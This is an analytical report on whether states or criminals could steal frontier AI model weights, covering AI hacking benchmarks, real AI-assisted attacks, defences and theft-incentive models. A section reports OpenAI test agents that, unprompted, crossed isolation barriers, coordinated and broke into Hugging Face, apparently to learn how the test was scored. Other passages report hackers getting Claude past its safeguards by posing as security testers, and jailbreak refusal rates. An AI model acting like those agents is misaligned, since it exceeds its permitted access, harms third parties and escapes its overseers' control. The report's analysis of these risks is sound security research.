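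AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. One, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 in May (Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*). The newer version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But nobody was defending either network, and the models started with access to it.

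In December AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The model has to take control of the research part of the network, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

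Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that attacks cost a median of $168 and took a median of 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, RAND's lowest class of attacker, an amateur with $1,000, could pay for five attacks, and a criminal syndicate with $1 million could pay for nearly 6,000. However, AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards turned off. An ordinary customer would have to get past those safeguards, while a thief with stolen weights could train the model to stop refusing.

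Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real developer's network. It had automatic protection but no security team to respond to an intrusion. One important Windows defence was off, the software lacked the latest fixes, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The models also only had to obtain one small secret, so the test did not show whether they could get a file of several terabytes out unnoticed.

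Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and said it was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

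*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, found clearer limits. The model found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Its average score for finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for evading detection was 52%, up from only 51%. If this pattern holds, AI has so far weakened monitoring less than it has weakened other defences.

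OpenAI still treats Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking. It defines that level as the ability to find and exploit zero-days in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI's standard was also cautious, since it said in August that it could not rule out the Critical level.

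### AI in real attacks

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The hackers got Claude to help by falsely presenting the attacks as legitimate security testing. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) reports that Claude did 80–90% of the work. But only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes made up passwords.

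Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese government was behind the campaign. China's embassy called this "unfounded speculation". No independent agency had confirmed Anthropic's claim when Fox Business published *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*.

In Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 based on who was behind it, how much Claude had helped and how much harm it did or could have done. The share with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

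Part of this rise may come from better detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. They also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and a high score does not mean that an attack succeeded. Most of the hackers still used Claude to prepare for attacks. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, though these accounts had some of the highest scores. GTG-1002 scored 100, though it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them mainly in having built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack by itself.

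By the summer of 2026 other groups were working in a similar way. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected its malware, the group's AI agents rewrote the malware until the software no longer detected it. Two Chinese undergraduates used Claude to search network equipment for flaws around the clock and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Anthropic does not say how many were real.

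The main change for a company trying to stop a theft in progress is that attackers move faster. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters went from a single stolen developer login to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another break-in, they took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, as much data as the one-trillion-weight model in the earlier example. AI speeds up break-ins, but it cannot raise the transfer speed of a capped connection. A thief could still use AI to compress the file or find a connection that the cap does not cover.

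The newest case involves Artex, a tool that automates attacks with AI. A Chinese engineer released it in the summer of 2026 to help organisations test their defences, and hackers then adopted it. On 4 December the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using it to breach several American agencies, including networks used by the CIA and FBI (Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026)). China denies involvement.

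An FBI alert of 13 November confirmed that attackers were using Artex and had sometimes gained high-level access in under three hours, but it did not link Artex to the agency breaches, or those breaches to China. Microsoft separately found a China-aligned group using Artex against hundreds of organisations, though this may not be the group that breached the agencies. Investigators had not established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. The CIA system described in earlier reports was unclassified.

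Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* explains that Artex floods its targets with attempts to exploit known flaws they have not yet fixed. A developer that fixes known flaws within hours should withstand most of these attempts, so Artex is better evidence of a threat to organisations that are slow to fix flaws than to the best-defended ones.

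Reports of AI-assisted attacks have also risen rapidly in Britain, where the NCSC received more in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the rise may have occurred because victims have become more likely to recognise and report AI's role.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest of these cases to an attack on an AI developer. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when, without any person telling them to, they broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

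METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored. OpenAI said Astra was not involved, so the agents were running on other models.

The case shows that AI agents can break into a real company in the AI industry without human direction. It also shows that a developer's own agents can get past the barriers around them, and developers rely on similar barriers to keep their weights from being taken out. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents as the likely attackers, even though they ran on systems it controlled.

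The Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence that AI could steal a leading model. Hugging Face exists to share files with the public, so it has to be much more open than a research cluster. The agents also had a great deal of computing power, which OpenAI paid for. A criminal group would have to buy or steal that power, though a leading state could easily afford it.

### What defenders gain

A developer of leading models usually has its newest model before any attacker does, and can use it to search its own software for flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives other organisations this head start. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that make or maintain important software, instead of releasing it to the public, and included up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone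 unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

These fixes also protect AI developers, who run much of the same software as everyone else. But finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them, and more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed when Anthropic announced the project.

AI can also help write the fixes and replace code that is prone to flaws. Many serious flaws come from programming languages that let a program read or write the wrong part of a computer's memory. Google began writing more of the new code for Android, its phone operating system, in languages that prevent this. The share of Android's security flaws that came from memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, although Google left most of the old code in place. If AI makes rewriting code much easier, developers could replace the old code as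 well.

Formal verification goes further. Programmers specify exactly what the software must do, then prove mathematically that it always does it. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers in Australia verified in 2009. Its code was only about 8,700 lines long, but the proof was about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years of work. Most companies could never afford to do this for their own software.

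AI that is good at mathematics could make such proofs much easier to produce. A simple program can check a finished proof, so the developer does not have to trust the AI that wrote it. The developer also needs to verify only the most important parts of its system, such as the program that limits outgoing data or releases the key to the weights. However, a proof covers only the properties someone thought to state, and it assumes that the hardware works as designed.

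AI also lets a developer monitor far more activity than people could. Anthropic uses it to monitor its own agents, and used Claude to analyse the large amount of data from its ten-day investigation of the GTG-1002 campaign.

The Russian group's self-rewriting programs show that scanning for known malicious software is becoming less useful. Monitoring the weights should remain useful for longer, because a thief who keeps changing a program's appearance still has to read the weights and move them somewhere. A developer that knows which few programs should ever read the weights can block or investigate any other program that tries.

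A developer can also make its models less useful to attackers. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those rates applied to real attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once with Astra and a more than 99% chance with GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeated attempts also give OpenAI more chances to notice the attacker and close the account, but this protection disappears once attackers have equally good open-weight models.

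### What AI does little about

AI does little to stop an authorised employee from stealing the weights. Monitoring software can flag unusual behaviour, but an employee who works with the weights as part of their job may do nothing unusual until the theft. AI could help a foreign intelligence service choose which employees to approach by searching public records for those with debts or relatives abroad.

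AI may help defenders indirectly if it reduces the number of people who need access. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) expects a leading American developer to cut the number of employees with access to its most valuable recent secrets from about 2,000 to about 100 as AI takes over research. But if 1% of employees with access were spies or under pressure from a foreign state, a group of 100 would still have a 63% chance of including at least one such person.

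Hardware is also slow to change. AI can help engineers design a safer chip, but the manufacturer still has to make it, and the developer has to install it in its data centres. A weakness in a chip that is already in use may be impossible to fix with software. The developer also has to trust the factories and suppliers that handled the equipment before it arrived.

Developers also rely on encryption to protect weights in storage and in transit. On 2 December the NSA said that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though a joint statement with other officials said that the risk was not immediate or widespread (Khaleej Times). Nobody has published the details. If an important encryption method failed, developers would have to replace it in every device and program that used it, and replacing it would not protect data that someone had already copied.

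Even ordinary fixes take time to reach the machines that need them, because engineers have to test them, restart systems and sometimes interrupt work that has been running for weeks. In the meantime, the published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. In the year to August 2026, 88% of the incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's annual report began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a real login, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. After Zero Energy, Haigh advised dealing with flaws within hours instead of days.

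An AI developer should be able to do this faster than most organisations, because it has money, skilled engineers and the best models. It can also shut down an internal research cluster without cutting off customers. But every shutdown delays research, which the developer's managers have to be willing to accept.

### Whether a developer can harden its defences in time

Suppose a developer builds a model that is much better at hacking than anything attackers have. It then has a limited time to prepare before attackers get an equally good model. It keeps pace if it can finish strengthening its defences within that time:

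months exposed = months needed to harden − months of lead

If the result is negative, the developer is ready before the attackers are.

The gap between open-weight and closed models gives a rough measure of the lead. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 matched models released 4 months earlier on individual hacking tasks and one released nearly 7 months earlier on the simulated networks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A long run on a network cost about $85 with the comparable Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable on the networks.

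Dean estimates that a top-priority government effort would take about 12 months to get a leading developer from SL3 to SL5. A developer that had prepared for years might do it in six months, the SL5 Task Force's target.

The table compares these times with four possible leads. The last two assume that the developer keeps its model to itself for six months before release.

| Time needed to harden | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 10-month lead | 13-month lead |
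|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month, to fix a set of software flaws | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months, to switch to SL5 after long preparation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 months, to go from SL3 to SL5 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

On these figures, a developer that fixes flaws quickly can stay ahead of attackers who depend on open-weight models. A developer that starts on SL5 only once a dangerous model exists would be exposed for five to eight months. Withholding the model for six months would reduce that to two months at most, but would also make the model more valuable to steal.

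The 12-month figure is a forecast from April 2025, and nobody has yet made the change. Dean's definition of SL5 is stricter than RAND's because it requires a 95% chance of stopping a top-priority state operation from stealing the weights in under two months. Dean also assumes that the government steps in after China has stolen a model. Security professionals in a poll that Dean cites showed some agreement that the change would take more than six months and require the highest level of government help. The starting point is also uncertain, because Anthropic told Reuters that RAND had made the assessments behind the Financial Times report without access to Anthropic's systems.

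The lead is just as uncertain. AISI warns that its result does not show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the lag held, attackers would have gained an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and would gain one matching GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. A 12-month effort that began when OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 would end in September 2027.

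Some attackers would not have to wait for open-weight models. GTG-1002 and the Russian group used Claude, so the developer's only advantage over them was its safeguards. A leading state could use unreleased models from its own companies. Anyone who stole a developer's best model would immediately have an equally good tool for attacking that developer again.

The formula also treats hardening as something a developer can finish. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows nearly sixfold during a 12-month programme. Defences designed for attackers at the start of the programme may be out of date by the end. Measures that do not depend on finding every flaw, such as disconnecting the network or keeping fewer copies of the weights, should stay useful for longer.

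### Why people disagree about who gains

Those who think attackers gain more point out that a developer has to protect every route to the weights, while a thief needs only one. AI lets the thief try many routes with little effort and replace any tool that the developer detects. Anthropic wrote in September that AI had "inverted the cost back onto defenders", since attackers could in theory adapt faster than defenders could respond. In December, AISI saw no evidence that the growth in hacking ability would slow.

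This argument assumes that attackers have good models without working safeguards, that defenders cannot respond as quickly, and that attackers lose little when an attempt fails. The last assumption is doubtful for a top-priority theft. A state may have spent years placing a source or compromising a supplier, and a failed attempt could end that access and lead the developer to improve its security.

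The opposite view is that AI helps defenders more, because software has a limited number of flaws and fixing one stops everyone from exploiting it. The developer can search first, with a better model and the full source code, while most attackers have to work from outside. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected defenders to gain more in the long run, after a difficult transition. It pointed to fuzzers, programs that search for flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers became a standard tool for defenders, despite early fears that they would mostly help attackers.

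A developer that relies on finding and fixing flaws before attackers can use them has to search very thoroughly. Suppose an attacker's model could find 20 usable flaws in a system. If the developer has a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one first, it has only a 12% chance of eliminating all 20. If its chance for each flaw is 99%, its chance of eliminating all of them rises to 82%. Independent layers of security help, because the attacker then needs a flaw in every layer.

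A developer's searches also help against an attacker only if they find the same flaws the attacker has found. In a 2017 RAND study of more than 200 zero-days, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart estimated that outsiders would discover only 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. If that rate still held, most of a state's existing stockpile would survive the developer's searches. But people had found those flaws by hand. AI can search far more code, and models trained on similar data may tend to find the same flaws, which would make old stockpiles lose their value faster. This would help defenders against states considerably, and Glasswing's results may eventually show whether it is happening.

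Defenders also need time to install the fixes, so AI probably helps attackers more than defenders when the target is a slow organisation with old equipment. An AI developer is better placed because it can search its own systems for flaws with the strongest model available and protect the weights with measures that work even if some flaws remain. But its suppliers and cloud providers may be slower, and a thief could attack them first.

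Premise 4 can be true even if AI does not favour attackers. If leading developers are at or just below SL3, a leading state could probably steal their weights without AI, so it would stay ahead if AI helped attackers and defenders equally. AI makes more difference to criminal groups, which SL3 is supposed to stop. If AI let these groups do what once took a state agency, the number of groups able to steal a model would rise from a handful to perhaps hundreds, and many of them could not be deterred by threats against a government.

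## Why states would want the weights more as models approach automated research

A state that is able to steal a model's weights may still decide not to. Spying costs money and puts sources at risk, and there may be easier ways to get most of what the model offers. In its simplest form, the decision is to steal if

chance of success × value of the model > cost of the operation + expected retaliation

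The value is what the state gains beyond what it could have without the theft, for instance by downloading an open-weight model. Expected retaliation is the chance that the victim notices and blames the right state, multiplied by the damage the victim's response would do. A failed attempt can also bring retaliation.

### What research ability adds to the value

A stolen model that only answers questions and writes code stops giving the thief an advantage once an equally good model is free to download, but one that also speeds up research leaves the thief with the extra progress made by then. Suppose a state's developers use the model for 10 months and it makes their research 50% faster. They finish work that would otherwise have taken 15 months, and the extra five months of progress remain useful after the model is out of date.

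*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that China could use models that companies keep for their own use to build its next generation of models, and could get them only by theft. Anthropic's Model 2 is one such model. The company told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that it was an exploratory version it did not intend to release. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of capability, or about a month of progress. But it has a much larger lead on the test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, so a general index may understate what such a model is worth to a thief.

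Research results can also be valuable in themselves. One example is the work behind the NSA's December warning about encryption. Gupta reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had developed software that could break some of the encryption standards protecting financial systems, communications and national security information. The NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Better encryption cannot protect data that adversaries have already copied. According to United Daily News, a rival state that obtained the discoveries, by theft or through its own research, could in theory decrypt a great deal of sensitive Western data.

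A spy could steal these discoveries without the weights, because a description of the method might fit in a short document. But a spy who stole the weights of a model that can make such discoveries could use it to make more. The details are still secret, and officials did not consider the risk immediate.

### A worked example

No state publishes such a calculation, so the figures here are assumptions. In this example, a state with a large AI industry is considering whether to steal an unreleased research model.

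- The model stays ahead of anything the state could download for 10 months (six months before release and four months after).
- It makes the state's AI research 50% faster, which adds five months of progress.
- The state values each month at $3 billion, so the model is worth $15 billion.
- The operation costs $500 million and has a 30% chance of success.
- The victim has a 50% chance of noticing and blaming the right state, and its response would cost the state $6 billion.

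The expected gain is 30% of $15 billion, or $4.5 billion. The expected cost is $500 million plus half of $6 billion, or $3.5 billion, so the state steals the model. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Change | Expected gain ($ billion) | Expected cost ($ billion) | Steal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Operation costs $1 billion | 4.5 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Chance of success is 20% | 3.0 | 3.5 | No |
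| Model already on sale, so useful for 4 months | 1.8 | 3.5 | No |
| Research only 10% faster | 0.9 | 3.5 | No |
| Retaliation costs $12 billion | 4.5 | 6.5 | No |
| Research twice as fast | 9.0 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Research twice as fast, retaliation costs $12 billion | 9.0 | 6.5 | Yes |

Doubling the cost of the operation to $1 billion, the most RAND allows for any attacker, does not change the decision, but the size of the research speed-up can. The theft is worthwhile only if the speed-up is above about 39%. Deterring the state would take a threat of $8 billion in retaliation if the speed-up were 50%, and $17 billion if the model doubled the pace of research.

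A 50% speed-up is plausible for a developer like Anthropic, given METR's findings about the company's recent acceleration. A thief with fewer chips and less experienced staff would gain less. However, the example leaves out the state's uses for the model other than AI research, such as hacking, which would make the theft more attractive.

The 30% chance of success is the weakest assumption. In one example of expert estimates from RAND (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable states would have more than an 80% chance. These estimates cover only one step of a theft, against a weakly protected company. If a theft took five such steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the whole operation would succeed 33% of the time. Better security would lower this figure, and a well-placed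 insider would raise it.

### What happens when other routes close

Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as it closes other ways of using Claude without safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the measures: checking customers' identities more strictly, limiting the zero-data-retention option, and defending against distillation.

Suppose the state in the worked example could get two of the five extra months by distilling models already on sale. Theft would then add only three months, worth $9 billion, and the expected gain of $2.7 billion would not cover the cost. If the developer stopped the distillation, theft would again be worth $15 billion, and the state would steal the weights.

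American policy is to make distillation less useful. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy and say it shortens their development times and lowers their costs. The agencies advise American developers to look for unusual patterns of use, share their findings with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that as such defences improve, companies that rely on distillation should have little confidence in the resulting models. If he is right, China will have more reason to look for other ways to get these capabilities, such as stealing model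 weights.

Developers may still have reason to close off distillation. The state in the example gains two months for certain if distillation is open, but if it is closed, the state has a 30% chance of gaining five months, or 1.5 months on average. Closing it therefore protects the developer's lead slightly better, but also creates a 30% chance that someone will run a research model outside its developer's control. A developer that cares more about controlled use than about its lead would have to improve its weight security at the same time.

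The new data centres that Anthropic also worries about would raise the chance that a theft succeeds. If a thief had an independent 5% chance at each site that held the weights, the chance of succeeding at one or more would be 23% with five sites, just too low for the theft to be worthwhile in the example, and 40% with ten. A developer can avoid much of this increase by keeping its research models at a few well-protected sites.

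### Export controls and the chips to run the model

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which limits how much a Chinese thief could do with stolen weights. If the state in the worked example had enough chips for only half of the speed-up, its expected gain would fall from $4.5 billion to $2.25 billion, and the state would not steal. The controls matter most if research depends on experiments close in size to the largest models, because extra copies of a stolen model could not then make up for missing chips.

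The same controls also give China a reason to steal weights. A country with few chips might need years to repeat a leading developer's training run, but stolen weights would let it skip the run. It would then need chips only to use the model and improve on it. The Cipher Brief article describes how Chinese developers could reduce that need further by distilling the stolen model into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The smaller models would probably be less capable, and it is unclear how much research ability they would keep.

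Tighter chip controls limit what a country can do with stolen weights, but they also make it harder to train an equally good model without stealing. Which effect is larger depends on how many chips the country has. A country with almost none could hardly use the model for research. The strongest motive to steal would belong to a country with enough chips to run tens of thousands of copies but too few to train a leading model quickly. China may be close to this position, although its developers' open-weight models show that it can also train good models itself.

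### Retaliation, and the choice to wait

The United States has so far done little to punish the theft of AI secrets. It sanctioned five Chinese companies over Linwei Ding's theft from Google, but only in October 2026, nearly three years after Google caught him. A state's theft of a research model would probably bring a harsher response. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model*, Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, pointed to two bipartisan bills in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and one that would let Congress review advanced chip sales to adversaries.

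Retaliation can also hurt the country that carries it out. China's Commerce Ministry has promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States uses distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. A state that expects the United States to avoid a trade war will take American threats less seriously.

A theft may also lead the developer to improve its security, which would make the next theft harder. OpenAI tightened its security although it had not lost any weights. It began in 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025 and OpenAI accused it of distillation. Babel, a Ukrainian news site citing the Financial Times, reports fingerprint checks on some rooms, systems cut off from the internet, and a rule that nothing may connect to the internet without specific approval.

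A thief may therefore do better to wait. In the worked example, stealing today's model brings an expected net gain of $1 billion. If next year's model will double the pace of research, stealing it would be worth $5.5 billion by the same calculation. If there is also a 50% chance that the developer will notice a theft today and tighten its security until a second attempt is not worth making, stealing now costs the state an expected $2.75 billion in lost opportunity. That is more than the $1 billion gain, so the state should wait. China's leaders face this choice in *AI 2027*. But if the developer will tighten its security anyway, the state would lose its best chance by waiting.

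This reasoning could explain why a capable state would not yet have stolen anything, so the lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence about what states will do once models can automate research. A state could still place a source inside the company early and wait to steal the weights.

Governments may not weigh costs and benefits as a single decision-maker would. An intelligence service gets credit for a successful theft, while the resulting sanctions hurt exporters. A government may also act out of fear. Jason Ross Arnold, in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), warns that the first country to develop artificial general intelligence could gain a "strategic monopoly on global power". If China's leaders believed America could gain such a monopoly, stealing the model would be worth far more to them than $15 billion, and hardly any retaliation short of war would deter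 them.

### How the incentives differ between states

China has the strongest combination of motive and means. Dawn reported that American intelligence agencies, in their 2025 threat assessment, wrote that China sought to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030. According to Defense One (2026), the agencies gave AI more prominence in their 2026 assessment and called China "the most capable competitor". These judgements are about competition in AI and come from one of the competitors, and they are not evidence of a plan to steal weights. Arnold, however, thinks Chinese intelligence services are "very likely" targeting American AI companies.

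China also has the best alternatives to theft. Its companies publish models only months behind the American ones, and they can legally hire people who have worked at American companies. These alternatives may make it unnecessary to steal a model that is already on sale. But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed in September that distillers, which train their models on the outputs of other companies' models, can "never get ahead" of the companies they copy. If he is right, the alternatives would not let China overtake America, though a stolen research model might.

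On 9 September China's Commerce Ministry called the American distillation claims baseless, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies use everywhere, and accused Washington of a double standard because American developers had distilled Chinese models. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The Commerce Ministry's point about common practice is more a defence of distillation than a denial that it happened, and it would not justify taking weights.

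Russia has capable spies but far fewer AI chips and no company close to the leading developers. In July 2026 alone, the NSA (2026) helped issue two warnings about Russian state hackers, one about phishing against users of an email system and one about attacks through routers. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told Axios in *NSA's new project takes aim at foreign AI hacks* (2023) that both Russia and China had shown interest in learning to target AI systems. Russia would probably get more from a stolen model in hacking and military work than in AI research. It has less to fear from retaliation because it is already under heavy sanctions. It might also publish the weights to weaken America's lead, which would end controlled use even though Russia could do little research with the model.

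North Korea would mostly want money. Its hackers have allegedly stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, according to *US Intel Warns*, an account of American intelligence officials' 2026 testimony to Congress. A model that is good at hacking would help them steal more, and running it takes few chips. North Korea would gain little from the model's research ability unless it could sell the weights to someone with more computing power. Further sanctions would barely deter a country that trades so little, so North Korea might attempt a theft that a richer state would consider too risky, but it would be less able than China or Russia to break into a well-defended developer.

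American allies have the weakest motive to steal weights. They can buy access to most of the same models, and if caught, they could lose intelligence sharing or military protection. They may still worry about relying on models that an American company or the US government could switch off. They may also want the versions of Claude that Anthropic offers American agencies, which refuse fewer national security requests and run on classified networks where, as of February 2026, Anthropic did not monitor how the agencies used them. An ally could ask for the same access, and the United States could reduce the temptation to steal by agreeing.

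## How likely a state is to steal a frontier model in time to matter

The argument depends on how likely a state is to steal a research-capable model before the period of controlled use would have ended anyway. Few people have published an estimate of how likely a state is to steal a frontier model, and the published questions are about slightly different events, either a state stealing any leading model or the public hearing about a theft.

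### The security forecast behind *AI 2027*

The most detailed forecast is Dean's April 2025 supplement to *AI 2027*, which draws on two anonymous polls of people who work on AI security. At a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 participants (78%) agreed that a state would "most likely" steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed.

The poll suggests only that most participants thought a theft more likely than not. The 78% is the share who agreed with the statement, and they could have put the chance of a theft at 55% or at 95%. A 50% chance over five years is about 13% a year. People who attend a workshop on AI security probably worry about theft more than most people do. The statement covered any frontier model, whether or not it could do research, and a theft that nobody discovered would make it true.

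In a smaller poll in January 2025, ten people gave an average 47% chance that, if a state stole a model in 2027, the US government would learn of it within a month. They gave a 42% chance that Stargate, a giant American data-centre project, or a cluster of similar size would meet SL5 before 2028.

For Dean, a developer meets a security level only if it has a 95% chance of stopping the attacker that level is meant to stop from stealing the weights in under two months. On this scale he puts the leading American developer at 2.2 in December 2024, 2.7 a year later and 3.3 in December 2026. In his forecast, China steals the developer's best model in early 2027, and the developer's security level then rises to 4.3 by August and 5 by December.

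By early December 2026 it was possible to compare part of this forecast with events.

| Measure | Forecast for December 2026 | What was known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security of weights | 3.3 | At or just below 3 at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Financial Times |
| AI hacking ability | Solves half of the tasks that take five experts five hours | In May, completed a simulated attack that would take one expert about 20 hours in 6 of 10 attempts |
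| Pace of AI research | Doubled by AI | Anthropic's model scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI |
| China's lag | About six months | Open-weight models about four months behind released closed ones |

The forecast has held up well so far, although the two columns do not measure exactly the same things. Security was slightly worse than Dean expected. AI hacking nearly reached the forecast level seven months early, though only against a network that nobody was defending.

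Dean's path for 2027 is much less certain, because it depends on events in the scenario. The developer reaches security level 5 (SL5) quickly only if the American government discovers China's theft within a month. Dean gives no probability for the theft. In his own poll, both the quick discovery and SL5 by the end of 2027 were slightly less likely than not, and he adjusted the figures upwards because AI advances so quickly in the scenario. If no theft alarms the government, real developers will probably improve their security more slowly than the scenario's developer and remain exposed for longer.

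The forecast may also underestimate the risk of a second theft. In its scenario, slower connections prevent one, but this works only if the model file is very large. Smaller or heavily compressed models would take much less time to steal.

### Prediction markets and surveys

Two forecasting sites have hosted questions about weight theft. People bet play money on Manifold, while Metaculus combines forecasts from volunteers. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce…* is about a disclosure by one of four companies, and Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed…* is about thefts by Russia. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* included a question on stolen or leaked weights, and Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027…* is about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The table compares these questions with the workshop poll.

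| Source and date | Respondents | What has to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop poll in Dean, November 2024 | 27 | A state steals frontier weights from an American company before 2030 | 78% agree that it most likely will |
| Metaculus, late 2024 | 6 | Someone steals or leaks the weights of any system by a frontier developer before 2030 | Too few forecasts to use |
| Manifold, December 2025 | 3 | An authoritative source publicly blames a Russian actor for stealing a large developer's weights before 2030 | 50% |
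| Manifold, May 2026 | 36 | Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses before 2027 that it believes a cyberattack took the weights of a proprietary model | 41% |
| Metaculus, September 2026 | 14 | Someone confirms before 2027 that the agents that attacked Hugging Face took OpenAI weights | 7% |

The 41% is weak evidence because so little was at stake that a single bet of 78 units of play money lowered the price from 43% to 40%. An automated trader placed that bet because it put the chance at 18%. Another had estimated about 25%, since a hacker had to get in and take the weights in particular, and the company then had to admit it. The price is hard to reconcile with these requirements. If a company would discover half of all thefts in time and disclose half of those, the chance of a disclosure would be only 25% even if a theft were certain. By early December, none of the four companies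 had announced a theft.

Only three people had traded on the question about Russia, so its price is less useful than its definition. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations by companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. A copy taken during training counts if training was at least 70% complete. The 2030 question on Metaculus is much looser, because the leak of an old and weak model would be enough.

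The 7% figure concerns AI agents acting on their own, so it can't be used to predict what states will do. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model.

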